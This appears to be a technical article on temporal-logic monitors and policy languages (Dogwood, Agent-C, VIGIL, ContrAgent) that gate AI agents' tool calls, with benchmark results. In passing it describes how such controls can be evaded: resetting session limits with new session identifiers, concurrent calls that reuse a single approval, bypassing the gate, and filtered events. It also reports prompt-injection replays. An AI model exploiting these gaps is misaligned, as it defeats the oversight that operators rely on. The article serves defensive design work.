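1. checked := confirm ∨ (¬close ∧ checked)
2. valid := (approve ∧ checked) ∨ (¬close ∧ valid)
3. report a violation if *isolate* is true and *valid* is false

The right-hand side of line 1 uses the old value of *checked*. Line 2 uses the new value of *checked* and the old value of *valid*.

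In the run below, the agent handles the first alert correctly but skips the check for the second. The table leaves out the steps where the agent opens a ticket, because they change neither bit.

| Step | Action | checked | valid | isolate → valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | confirm | true | false | true |
| 2 | approve | true | true | true |
| 3 | isolate | true | true | true |
| 4 | close | false | false | true |
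| 5 | approve | false | false | true |
| 6 | isolate | false | false | false |

Closing the first ticket resets both bits. At step 5 the supervisor approves, but *checked* is false, so the approval doesn't make *valid* true. The monitor reports the violation at step 6, when the agent isolates the machine.

The monitor never rereads a step of the log after updating its bits. For a formula with m subformulas and a run of n steps, it takes time proportional to m × n. Havelund and Roşu store the old and new value of each subformula, so the memory is 2m bits however long the run is. The example has nine different subformulas, so it needs 18 bits, but only the bits *checked* and *valid* carry information from one step to the next.

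Unlike the table of update rules, their paper gives Yφ the value of φ at the first step, as if the system had always been in its first state. They do this because someone may start a monitor in the middle of a run, when the best guess about the unseen past is that nothing changed. This makes ¬Y true always false, so formulas can't use it to pick out the first step. Under either convention, a monitor that starts after the supervisor has approved an isolation wrongly reports a violation when the agent isolates the machine.

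### Why safety fits this method and liveness does not

The algorithm checks formulas of the form Gα, where α is pure past, by evaluating α at every step. These formulas can express every safety property that LTL can, according to a theorem by Chang and others that Cimatti and colleagues use.

The idea behind the theorem is to let α mean "the steps so far can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property". If a trace satisfies the property, α is true at every step, because the trace itself is such a continuation. If a trace violates a safety property, then by the definition of safety there is a step after which every continuation violates it, and α is false at that step. So Gα is true of exactly the traces that satisfy the property. A pure-past formula can express this α, which follows from known results about the finite sequences that such formulas can describe.

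Rosu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, proves a similar result that does not depend on a particular logic. For finite traces, infinite traces and both together, the safety properties are exactly those that require every finite prefix of a trace to meet some condition.

Rewriting a rule in this form often moves the check to the action the rule forbids. For example, "after closing the ticket, never isolate" is G(close → G ¬isolate) with future operators. The equivalent past version is

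G(isolate → H ¬close)

When the agent is about to isolate a machine, a monitor for the past version only has to look up one bit, and it can still stop the agent at that point. The policy languages that check an agent's tool calls one at a time rely on this.

Past formulas also have an advantage when a rule refers to data, as in "isolate a machine only after an approval for that same machine". Such rules need first-order temporal logic, which adds variables and quantifiers over objects such as machines. A monitor needs a deterministic automaton, and *A general automata model for first-order temporal logics (extended version)* (Geatti, Gianola and Gigante, 2024) shows that any pure-past formula of this logic translates directly into one. The paper leaves open how to remove nondeterminism from its automata in general.

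Liveness properties don't fit the form Gα, because a violation of Gα always shows at a particular step. A past-time monitor therefore can't fully check the ticket rule, but it can report at each step whether a ticket is open, or enforce a deadline for closing it.

### Monitoring the future

A monitor can also work directly with future operators, including those in liveness rules. One method, *progression*, rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the run must satisfy. For the ticket rule it gives:

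| Action | What the rest of the run must satisfy |
|---|---|
| open | F close ∧ G(open → F close) |
| confirm | F close ∧ G(open → F close) |
| close | G(open → F close) |

Opening a ticket adds the obligation F close, checking the alert leaves it in place, and closing the ticket removes it.

The other method builds a deterministic automaton for the formula before the run starts, so the monitor follows only one transition per step. The automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but common rules usually need much smaller ones. Bauer and colleagues built three-valued monitors for a well-known collection of specifications from practice, and almost all of the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

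Winkler and colleagues compared progression with automata for LTLf. Their monitors are *anticipatory*, which means that the verdict depends on both the run so far and its possible finite continuations. There are four verdicts:

| | No continuation changes this | Some continuation changes this |
|---|---|---|
| The run so far satisfies the formula | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| The run so far violates the formula | permanently violated | currently violated |

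For the log with an open ticket, the verdict on the ticket rule is "currently violated", and closing the ticket changes it to "currently satisfied". These verdicts give the LTLf answer and indicate whether it can change, so they are more informative for this rule than a permanent "inconclusive". A safety property is never "currently violated", because no continuation can repair a violation.

To find the verdict by progression, the monitor rewrites the formula twice at each step. The first rewriting treats the run as finished and shows whether the run so far satisfies the formula. The second treats the run as continuing and leaves a formula that the rest of the run must satisfy. If the run so far satisfies the original formula, the monitor checks whether any continuation can violate the remaining one. Otherwise, it checks whether any continuation can satisfy it.

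That check can give a warning before the agent does anything a past-time monitor would flag. Suppose the agent must isolate a machine at some point, F isolate, and must never do so after closing the ticket, G(close → G ¬isolate). If it closes the ticket without having isolated a machine, the rest of the run must satisfy both F isolate and G ¬isolate, which is impossible, so the verdict at *close* is "permanently violated". The past version of the second rule, G(isolate → H ¬close), is still true at that step. The first rule requires something to happen, so a past formula can check it only at the end of the run.

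Safety rules can conflict in the same way. Suppose that on an infinite run the agent must isolate a machine at the step after every approval, and must never isolate one after closing a ticket. If an approval comes after a closing, a violation is inevitable, and a three-valued monitor reports it at the approval. With the past versions of the two rules,

G(Y approve → isolate) ∧ G(isolate → H ¬close)

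the violation appears one step later. Adding G ¬(approve ∧ O close) makes the past-time monitor equally early. By the argument behind the safety theorem, some past formula always gives the earliest possible warning, but someone has to work out what the rules jointly imply. An anticipatory monitor does this automatically, at a cost.

Winkler and colleagues measured that cost on two sets of problems. One came from a competition for synthesis tools, which construct programs from formulas. The other came from business processes, where each formula joined many rules mined from a real event log. They gave each method three minutes per formula and trace. The results for the 3,637 business-process problems were:

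| Method | Problems completed | Median time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automata, built with Lydia | 2,621 | 0.09 s | 0.80 s |
| Automata, built with Spot | 2,621 | 0.01 s | 2.11 s |
| Progression | 3,535 | 0.19 s | 2.71 s |
| Spot and progression in parallel | 3,577 | 0.11 s | 4.42 s |

The times cover only completed problems, so methods that complete more of the hard ones have higher average times. The parallel method starts with progression and switches to the automaton once it is ready. Over both sets, progression handled 18% more problems than automata, and the parallel method handled about 30% more than automata.

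Automata were about twice as fast as progression where both succeeded. Nearly all automata failures happened because the program ran out of time while still building the automaton. Progression spent 62% of its time checking what could still happen. It failed mainly where the final verdict was permanent, probably because proving that no suitable continuation exists is harder for its solver than finding one.

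The gap was wider for rules with arithmetic, such as "x always increases and at some point equals 2". A run permanently violates this rule if x jumps from 0 to 3. Progression completed 32 of 36 such problems, and automata completed 19. No algorithm can decide every case with arithmetic, so either method may run forever on some formulas.

For an agent with a short, fixed list of rules and many runs, these results favour automata, because an automaton built once can check every run. Progression suits long lists of rules and can also report which rule the agent has broken. The comparison used only formulas with future operators, so it doesn't show how either method would compare with a past-time monitor, which needs neither a large automaton nor a search through continuations.

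### Attempts and effects

A monitor that can block actions must also distinguish attempting an action from completing it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, which connects monitors to AI agents and can hold a tool call until the monitors have evaluated it. If a monitor blocks the call, the agent has attempted the action, but it has had no effect.

Suppose the agent asks to isolate a machine without approval, the monitor blocks it, and the agent then gets approval and asks again. Let *request* be true when the agent asks to isolate a machine. The table compares a monitor that evaluates the whole log with a *gate*, which evaluates only the past condition at the current step.

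| Event | G(request → O approve) on the log so far | request → O approve at this step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a ticket | no violation | true |
| The agent requests an isolation | violated | false, so the gate blocks it |
| The supervisor approves | violated | true |
| The agent requests the isolation again | violated | true, so the gate allows it |

The log monitor correctly reports that the agent once made an unapproved request, even if that request was blocked. But if the system blocks every action while this monitor reports a violation, the agent can never act again. Ferrando's example, a monitor for "never an unapproved request", behaves the same way. The gate instead rejects the unapproved request, records the approval and lets the later request through. A deployment can use both, with the log monitor keeping a record for auditors.

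Resetting the log monitor after each blocked request is an unsafe alternative, because a reset deletes the monitor's record of which approvals were given and which ones a supervisor later withdrew.

The distinction also affects which propositions a rule should use. Suppose each approval covers one isolation, and a supervisor approves one. The agent names the wrong machine, another monitor blocks the request, and the agent tries again with the right machine. If the rule counts the blocked request as an isolation, the approval is already used up and the gate rejects the second request. Let *isolated* be true only when an isolation has actually taken place. The condition

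request → (¬isolated S approve)

then allows the second attempt.

Ferrando proves that a gate keeps every sequence of completed actions safe under four conditions:

1. Every action with an effect passes through a gate.
2. The system handles these actions one at a time, so that the gate judges each against what has really happened.
3. The gate rejects every action that would make the sequence unsafe.
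4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, really does stop the action.

The proof is a short induction. The empty sequence is safe, a blocked action leaves the sequence unchanged, and the gate releases an action only if the resulting sequence is also safe. The conditions are hard to meet in practice. The first fails if the agent can call a tool without going through the gate, and the second can fail if two calls are made at the same time.

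Ferrando tested the approach on an incident-response agent with two monitors. A past-time monitor allowed a repair only if an approval had occurred within the last six steps and a backup within the last three. It also blocked any report flagged as containing a secret. The other monitor checked the text and destination of each outgoing report. Scripts, not a language model, chose the actions in seven test runs, which contained six unsafe requests and 28 safe decisions.

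| Active monitors | Unsafe requests that went through | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 0 |
| past-time monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| report monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

The past-time monitor missed a report to a forbidden address and a secret that the application had failed to flag. The report monitor missed an unapproved repair and one whose approval was too old. When a run continued after a blocked request, the gate allowed the next valid one. The small scripted test shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't measure how often a real agent would make unsafe requests. Four further runs, one for each scenario, used a small language model. Three of them included an unsafe action, and the gate blocked it each time.

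A gate's decisions also depend on which events reach it. In another test, each report needed an approval for the same incident. When Ferrando removed the incident labels from the monitor's input, an approval for one incident let through a report about another. When approvals no longer reached the monitor, it blocked both legitimate reports.

Time limits make this dependence less obvious. In the earlier example with *checked* and *valid*, leaving out irrelevant steps changed nothing. But the condition "an approval within the last six steps" counts only the steps the monitor receives, so filtering out routine diagnostic calls makes an old approval look recent.

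## Which temporal operators do policy languages for AI agents offer?

Most rules in policy languages for agents refer to earlier events, because the system enforcing them must allow or block each tool call before it runs, when only the past is known. The languages differ in whether a rule can also require a later action, how they compare data from different steps, and how they handle overlapping calls.

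### Looking back within a time window

Amazon Web Services (AWS) released the policy language Dogwood as open source in August 2026. It extends Cedar, an earlier AWS language whose rules permit or forbid a request based on that request alone. A Dogwood rule can also include a "when temporal" block, which refers to earlier tool calls. AWS supports Dogwood in AgentCore, its service for running agents, where a gateway outside the language model accepts or rejects each call. The gateway rejects every call that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule.

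The gateway keeps a history for each session, which is a group of calls with the same session identifier. The history has three kinds of event. A *request* is a call that the agent asks to make, a *response* is a call that succeeded, and an *error* is a call that a rule rejected or that failed. AWS's *Temporal policies* lists two operators that look for such events, along with counts and sums over them:

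| Dogwood | True at the current step when |
|---|---|
| formerly within 1h ψ | ψ was true at some step in the last hour |
| φ since within 1h ψ | ψ was true at some step in the last hour, and φ has been true at every step after it |

These are the past operators O and S with a time limit. Both include the current step.

As InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports, Dogwood's core is a subset of metric first-order temporal logic. This adds limits in real time, the "metric" part, to first-order temporal logic with its variables and quantifiers. For example, the rule "isolate a machine only if a supervisor approved that same machine within the last hour" is

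G ∀m (isolate(m) → O≤1h approve(m))

A Dogwood rule omits the G and the quantifier because the gateway evaluates the rule at every request and m is the machine named in that request. In an AWS example, an agent may transfer money only to an account number that an earlier lookup returned, so it can't send money to one it made up.

Before Cedar decides, the Dogwood interpreter evaluates each temporal condition against the history and passes Cedar the result as an ordinary field. The field serves as a history variable, but the interpreter maintains it, so the policy author doesn't have to write the update code.

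### An approval that works once

The next rule adapts an example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* to the incident-response agent, with shortened names. It allows one isolation per approval:

```
permit (principal, action == isolate, resource)
when temporal {
  !isolate::response since within 1h approve::response
};
```

In the notation of the earlier sections, the condition is ¬isolated S≤1h approved, where *isolated* and *approved* are true when the respective call succeeds. The gateway decides a series of requests as follows:

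| Time | Event | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | isolate | deny | no approval yet |
| 9:05 | approve | allow | a separate rule permits approvals |
| 9:10 | isolate | allow | nothing isolated since 9:05 |
| 9:15 | isolate | deny | the isolation at 9:10 used up the approval |
| 9:20 | approve | allow | as at 9:05 |
| 9:25 | isolate | allow | nothing isolated since 9:20 |
| 9:30 | approve | allow | as at 9:05 |
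| 10:45 | isolate | deny | the last approval is over an hour old |

The rule has to match responses. If it matched "isolate::request", the request under evaluation would itself count as an isolation since the approval, and the gateway would deny every isolation. Leaving out the Y in G(isolate → Y(¬isolate S approve)) is the same mistake in LTL. AWS warns about this mistake in a rule that imposes a pause between transfers, where matching on requests would forbid transfers forever.

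The rule doesn't yet specify which machine the approval is for. To add this, the policy author must name the same machine on both sides of the "since". If only the approval names the machine, isolating machine A also uses up an approval for machine B.

### Three transfers at once

Looking for responses causes a different problem when an agent makes several calls at the same time. InfoQ recounts an example from AWS's announcement in which a rule caps transfers at $5,000 and three requests for $2,000 arrive before any transfer has finished. Suppose that one version of the rule adds the current amount to the total of completed transfers, while the other adds up all requests, including the current one:

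| Request | Completed transfers plus this one | Decision | All requests so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | $0 + $2,000 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| second | $0 + $2,000 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| third | $0 + $2,000 | allow | $6,000 | deny |

The first version lets $6,000 through. It would have denied the third transfer if each had finished before the next was requested, so a test that makes one call at a time wouldn't reveal the fault. The second version works in both cases, though a transfer that the gateway allows and the bank then rejects still counts towards the cap.

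The one-use approval has the same weakness. If the agent asks to isolate two machines at once, neither isolation has finished when the gateway decides, so one approval covers both. The LTL version Y(¬request S approve) would prevent this because it covers requests up to the previous step. But AWS doesn't list Y among the service's operators, and with this version a failed attempt would also use up the approval. AWS advises waiting for the response to one call before making another that depends on it, but rules are partly meant for uncooperative agents, which may not follow that advice.

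### What a stored history costs

A Cedar decision needs only the current request, while Dogwood has to store events, and evaluation can take longer as the log grows. According to InfoQ, AWS requires anyone who runs the language themselves to use trustworthy timestamps, authenticate events, store them durably, and keep each customer's history from reaching any other customer. AWS intends the open-source interpreter for testing, not for production.

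The managed service also requires each temporal condition to have a time window of at most 24 hours and allows at most three temporal operators per rule. A policy author can still enforce a longer chain of preconditions by writing one rule per link, such as "approve only after a check" and "isolate only after an approval". Splitting a rule doesn't get around the time limit, so "never contact anyone outside the company after reading confidential data" can be enforced for at most 24 hours after the data is read.

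The history covers one session, and the caller chooses the session identifier. An agent that controls its own identifier can start a new session and get a fresh $5,000 limit, so AWS warns against relying on such limits to stop a determined caller. Changing a temporal rule ends open sessions because their histories no longer match the current rules.

A larger drawback is that Cedar's automated analysis tools don't work on temporal conditions. According to InfoQ, AWS gives this as the reason for creating a separate language instead of extending Cedar. These tools reason about all possible requests, not just the ones someone tests. Similar analysis of temporal rules could catch mistakes like the pause rule that accidentally forbids transfers forever. Satisfiability is decidable for propositional LTL but not for first-order logic in general, even without temporal operators. Evaluating a rule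 on a recorded history is much easier, so a gateway can still enforce rules that no tool can fully analyse.

Dogwood also can't yet require that something eventually happens, although AWS has put liveness properties on its roadmap. Dogwood therefore can't express the ticket rule G(open → F close). The closest substitute is to forbid opening a second ticket while the first is still open, using the condition "no close since an open". In AgentCore, this condition stops holding after 24 hours, when the opening is no longer in the window.

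Some limits come from the AgentCore service rather than the open-source language. AWS notes that "count" in AgentCore doesn't distinguish who caused the events it counts, so a policy can't use it to require approval from two different supervisors. The open-source language has an operator, count_distinct_within, that counts distinct values.

### Asking whether the run can still comply

Agent-C, a research system, can state obligations about the future as well as preconditions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give it five predicates. Leaving out their conditions on data, these correspond to LTL formulas:

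| Agent-C | LTL |
|---|---|
| Forall(p, c): condition c holds at every p | G(p → c) |
| Exists(p, c): c holds at some p | F(p ∧ c) |
| Before(p, q): q happens before every p | G(p → Y O q) |
| After(p, q): q happens after every p | G(p → X F q) |
| Seq(p, q): at some point p happens, and later q | F(q ∧ Y O p) |

The conditions on data can compare the arguments of two calls, the output of an earlier call, and facts that the tools store. For example, a shop's agent must look up a user whose identifier matches the order's owner before it reads that order.

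When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic. It then uses Z3 to check whether the run can be continued and ended in a way that satisfies all the rules. Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical constraints over numbers, text and other data. If Z3 finds such a continuation, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to the start of the call and resample from there, but with commercial models it has to send the whole prompt again.

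Agent-C checks possible continuations, as the anticipatory monitors for LTLf do, so it can block a call that breaks no rule by itself. For example, if the agent must isolate a machine at some point but may not do so after closing the ticket, Agent-C blocks the call to close the ticket until the machine has been isolated.

An unmet obligation is harder to handle, since a gate can block an action but can't make the agent perform one. With After(open, close), a ticket can stay open as long as the agent might still close it. If the model tries to finish with the ticket open, the solver detects the violation and Agent-C records an error ending. The proof that completed runs comply excludes runs that end this way.

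None of the five predicates can say that nothing happened *between* two calls. If the calls carry no data, the predicates can't distinguish these traces:

1. approve, isolate, approve, isolate
2. approve, isolate, isolate, approve, isolate

Only the first trace has a fresh approval for each isolation. But in both traces, every isolation has an earlier approval, every approval has a later isolation, and each action occurs both before and after the other. The remaining combinations also have the same result in both traces. The rule becomes expressible if every isolation includes a reference to the approval it relies on, because the policy author can then forbid two isolations with the same reference.

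Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with 115 from a shop and 50 from an airline. They compared it with AgentSpec, which checks a rule when a particular action triggers it, and DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges whether the agent follows a written policy. The results for the model Qwen3-32B, in percent of tasks, were:

| Safeguard | Shop: compliant | Shop: compliant and successful | Airline: compliant | Airline: compliant and successful |
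|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100.0 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 35.8 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |

Agent-C guarantees full compliance with correctly formalised rules, so the success columns are more informative. Its success rate was much higher than AgentSpec's on the shop tasks and slightly lower on the airline tasks. It took an average of 480 seconds per task, compared with 333 without a safeguard.

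Stronger models gained less. The conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that compliant success rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. The safeguard mattered more when users tried to make the agent break the rules. In 17 such shop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request 29% of the time without a safeguard and never with Agent-C.

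### Following one value through a run

A monitor can detect some violations only if it tracks where a value came from. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes video for a self-driving car. One step estimates how the camera moved, and a later step uses that estimate to find moving objects. The agent validates the final result but not the estimate, although the rules require both. Each call looks normal, and a rule that required only "some validation" could pass or fail for the wrong reason.

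VIGIL's language has six temporal forms:

| Form | Meaning | LTL on finite traces |
|---|---|---|
| abs(p) | p never happens | G ¬p |
| prec(p, q) | p only after q | G(p → Y O q) |
| resp(p, q) | q after every p | G(p → X F q) |
| bresp(p, q) | q within the next ℓ events after every p | as above, with a limit on F |
| rslv(p, q) | q at or after the last p | G(p → (q ∨ X F(p ∨ q))) |
| until(p, q, b) | after p, no b until q | G(p → X_w(¬b W q)) |

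The last formula assumes that b and q never happen at the same step. VIGIL's "until" uses the weak operator W, despite its name. For anything the six forms don't cover, a policy author can combine "always" with operators for "at some earlier point" and "at some later point".

A variable shared by both patterns ties a rule to one value. The rule for the car is

prec(consume(x), validate(x))

which requires the agent to have validated the same x that it now consumes. The one-use approval needs two statements, prec(isolate, approve) and until(isolate, approve, isolate). Together they express the future-only version of the fresh-approval rule.

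VIGIL turns each call into an event with named arguments, an output and a status. A language model translates the written instructions for a tool into the six forms. Z3 then checks the resulting rules against the recorded events and, when a rule fails, identifies the event responsible. VIGIL checks prohibitions and preconditions before each call, and obligations such as resp only at the end of the run. Unlike Agent-C, it doesn't consider possible continuations.

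Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which they had labelled 72 as violations:

| System | Violations found, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Progent allows only calls that a policy lists, so it blocked many harmless calls that were not listed. VIGIL found 96% of the violations, but only 64% when Li and colleagues removed the calls' arguments from its events. Temporal operators that cannot refer to those arguments would therefore have missed about a third of the violations VIGIL caught.

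VIGIL's advantage over the language-model judge depends on the kind of violation. On 629 runs from AgentDojo, where most violations are visible in a single call, VIGIL had an F1 score of 94.2% and the judge had 94.1%.

The remaining errors came from outside the logic. VIGIL missed a script that wrote an archive and deleted the original file without checking the archive, because both actions happened inside one call. The language model also caused a false alarm by translating a rule about *bulk* calendar changes as one about all calendar changes. Translation took about 4 of the 4.4 seconds per run, while the solver took 0.27.

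Li and colleagues then ran published tool packages from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, with harmless stand-ins for external commands. In 216 runs, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which 34 were real violations. In one violation, the agent had instructions to stop if a command-line program was missing or outdated, but it continued after the version check failed.

### Future operators and stored facts

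In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write their rules in LTLf with only the future operators X, F, G and U. Their system, ContrAgent, keeps facts about the past in counters and named values, which again serve as history variables. A condition such as "the agent has called this tool at most five times" is therefore an ordinary proposition that the monitor evaluates at each step.

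Each contract consists of an *assumption* about the agent's environment and a *guarantee* about the agent. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid limits and guarantee that the agent keeps refunds within them. If the service fails, the monitor doesn't attribute the failure to the agent. None of the other languages described here makes this distinction.

One of their example guarantees requires an approval to occur, forbids refunds before it and limits each refund to $42. The first two parts amount to ¬refund U approve. As with the similar rule in *CaMeLoT*, a session with no refund request or approval ends in a violation. Using W instead of U would avoid this.

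The monitor uses progression and blocks a call if the formula for the rest of the run becomes "false". If a rule requires a particular tool at the next step, the monitor notifies the agent and rejects any other call. If the agent is about to finish with an unmet obligation, the monitor sends a reminder, and the contract fails if the agent ignores it.

ContrAgent can analyse contracts before using them because their temporal part is propositional. Dogwood's temporal conditions don't allow this. ContrAgent checks whether all the contracts can hold together and, if not, lists the smallest groups that conflict, but at run time it checks each contract separately. Suppose one contract requires an isolation and another forbids isolation after the ticket is closed. Closing the ticket before the isolation breaks neither contract immediately, so ContrAgent reports a violation of the first contract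 at the end of the run, whereas Agent-C would reject the attempt to close the ticket.

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, where customer-service agents must follow written procedures. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91% | 32% | – |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
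| second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

Prompting and the judge blocked most forbidden tasks but also stopped many permitted ones. Their gap with ContrAgent grew with the length of the procedure. The prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks with ten or more constraints, while ContrAgent completed at least 77% at every length.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo's recorded prompt-injection attacks on 22 models. The contracts cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, but the researchers decided which recipients and files were legitimate by using the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment wouldn't have. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved no malicious tool call. For instance, some only persuaded the agent to write something misleading in its reply. Contracts learned from the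 attacks themselves reduced the success rate to 1.7%, but the researchers tested them on the same attacks.

The contracts were used to grade 4,464 finished runs on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Depending on the domain, Claude 3.7 solved 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, but it broke a rule in at least one attempt at each of those tasks. Much of this comes from one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude broke that rule in 97% to 99% of its successful runs, so the result is better evidence of careless rule-following than of harm.

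### When there is no single order of events

All these languages assume that events form a sequence. When several agents work at once, a central log can still put their actions in order, but the order may not reflect what each agent knew. Suppose a supervising agent must approve before a response agent isolates a machine:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:01 | The supervising agent approves and sends a message |
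| 10:00:02 | The response agent isolates the machine |
| 10:00:03 | The message reaches the response agent |

In the log, the approval comes first, so isolate → O approve is true at 10:00:02. But the response agent couldn't have known about the approval and would have isolated the machine without it.

Causal Past Logic, which dates from May 2026, addresses such cases by defining the past of an event as the earlier events whose effects the agent could have seen: the agent's own earlier steps, the events behind any message it has received, and everything in the past of those events. Under this definition, the approval isn't in the past of the isolation, so the isolation violates the rule.

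The two readings can also differ in the other direction. If the message at 10:00:01 withdraws an earlier approval, the log shows the isolation after the withdrawal, but under the causal reading the agent acted correctly on everything it could have known.

The better reading depends on the rule's purpose. The causal past is fairer for judging whether an agent followed its instructions, but a rule meant to protect the machine should check whether an approval was in force. With a central gate, the two readings largely agree on completed actions, because the gate has received the approval by the time it allows the isolation, which puts the approval in the isolation's causal past. They still differ when agents act without a common gate. Dogwood's roadmap includes rules for handing work between agents.

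### The languages compared

All four languages in the table evaluate one run at a time, so none can express the requirement that an agent always be able to halt. *CaMeLoT* can express such requirements because it checks all the branches of a plan before the agent starts.

| Language | Direction of operators | Can rules compare data values? | When does it evaluate rules? | What can't it state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
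| Dogwood | past | yes, between earlier events and the current request, with counts and sums | at each request | that something must eventually happen; in AgentCore, also anything over 24 hours old or in another session |
| Agent-C | past and future | yes, between two calls, and with facts stored by the tools | before each call and at the end | that nothing happened between two calls, unless the data reveal it; what the very next step must be |
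| VIGIL | past and future | yes, whether two steps share a value, and whether a value matches a pattern | before each call; obligations at the end | a limit on a running total |
| ContrAgent | future, with stored facts about the past | yes, with fixed limits and stored values | before each call, when results arrive and at the end | a match with an earlier value that the monitor hasn't stored |

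## Does the choice change when an agent is planned or trained to satisfy the formula?

Policy languages are used to check the actions an agent proposes, but a formula can also help produce the agent's behaviour. A planner can search for actions that satisfy the formula, a synthesis tool can construct a controller that satisfies it whatever the environment does, and a training process can turn it into a reward. Whether the operators refer to the past or the future matters more in these tasks than in model checking, where adding past operators to LTL leaves the problem in the same complexity class.

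### Why the automaton can't guess

The automata in LTL model checkers may have several possible moves at a step, and they accept a trace if some sequence of choices meets the acceptance condition. A checker can allow this because it examines whole runs, but an agent has to act before it knows how the run will continue.

A planner can wrongly conclude that no strategy guarantees a goal if it treats an automaton's choices as the agent's moves. Every run satisfies the goal F reply ∨ G ¬reply, "the supervisor replies at some point or never does", so every strategy guarantees it. But one automaton for this goal starts by choosing between a branch that accepts only runs with a reply and a branch that accepts only runs without one. If the agent has to make that choice, the supervisor may stay silent after the agent picks the first branch or reply after it picks the second, so the planner finds no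 strategy that guarantees the goal.

A deterministic automaton has exactly one move at each step, so its state depends only on what has already happened. Synthesis needs this, and so does planning when actions have uncertain outcomes. Rewards need it too, because each history must lead to exactly one reward. If every action has a certain outcome, a nondeterministic automaton is enough, because the planner can choose the automaton's moves along with the actions.

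### The automaton for the fresh-approval rule

A pure-past formula translates directly into a deterministic automaton that stores only the bits a past-time monitor updates at each step. With n bits, the automaton has at most 2ⁿ states.

On a finite trace, the rule that each isolation needs its own approval is H(isolate → Y(¬isolate S approve)). Two bits are enough. *Unused* records whether there has been an approval with no isolation since, and *broken* records whether the agent has violated the rule. Once *broken* is true, *unused* no longer matters, so three states remain:

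| State | After *approve* | After *isolate* | After any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (start) | ready | violated | none |
| ready | ready | none | ready |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

The automaton accepts in *none* and *ready*. On the trace "approve, isolate, isolate", it moves to *ready*, back to *none*, and then to *violated*. On infinite runs, a controller satisfies the rule exactly when it keeps the automaton out of *violated*.

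For a future formula, a nondeterministic automaton can guess which subformulas will turn out true, but a deterministic one has to track every guess that is still possible. With n subformulas there are 2ⁿ possible guesses, and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of guesses.

Some short LTLf formulas need that many states. One is the earlier example "at some earlier step, all settings were the same as at the last step", because any step could be the last. Past operators don't help here, since the pure-past version is exponentially long.

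### What planning and synthesis cost

De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022), in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, compare the two kinds of goal:

| | Pure-past goal | LTLf goal |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic automaton, worst case | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Planning with certain outcomes | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Planning with uncertain outcomes, by size of the goal | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
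| Planning with uncertain outcomes, by size of the domain | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis for LTL on infinite traces is 2EXPTIME-complete. Synthesis takes less time for safety rules of the form Gα, where α is pure past. The automaton for α has at most exponentially many states, and the controller only has to avoid the states where α is false, so synthesis takes time exponential in the length of α.

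Rewriting an existing future formula does not reliably give this saving. The best known translation from LTLf into pure-past formulas is triply exponential, so De Giacomo and colleagues recommend past operators for requirements that are naturally about the past. *An optimal pastification algorithm for LTL[X, F] and LTL[X,G]*, by Artale, Geatti and colleagues (May 2026), gives a singly exponential translation for formulas whose only temporal operators are X and F, and proves that no method can do better in general. The algorithm restates each condition looking back from the latest step it mentions. For example, it turns F(confirm ∧ X close), "the agent confirms and then immediately closes", into XF(close ∧ Y confirm). The leading X is redundant here because Y confirm is false at the first step.

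Worst-case complexity can also be a poor guide to performance in practice. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that the best translators from LTLf to deterministic automata often work well, even though no fixed number of stacked exponentials can bound the worst case of their method. Winkler and colleagues found when comparing monitors that these translators can still fail on long lists of rules.

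### Mixing past and future on infinite runs

An agent that runs indefinitely may need both past and future operators, as in "whenever an approved isolation fails, the agent eventually reports it". Infinite runs also need a stronger kind of deterministic automaton, since no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises FG ¬isolate. A deterministic *parity automaton* can recognise it, using a number assigned to each state and accepting a run if the lowest number that recurs forever is even. Two states are enough for FG ¬isolate, numbered 1 after an isolation and 2 after anything else. The automaton rejects a run in which isolations recur forever, because 1 then recurs forever too.

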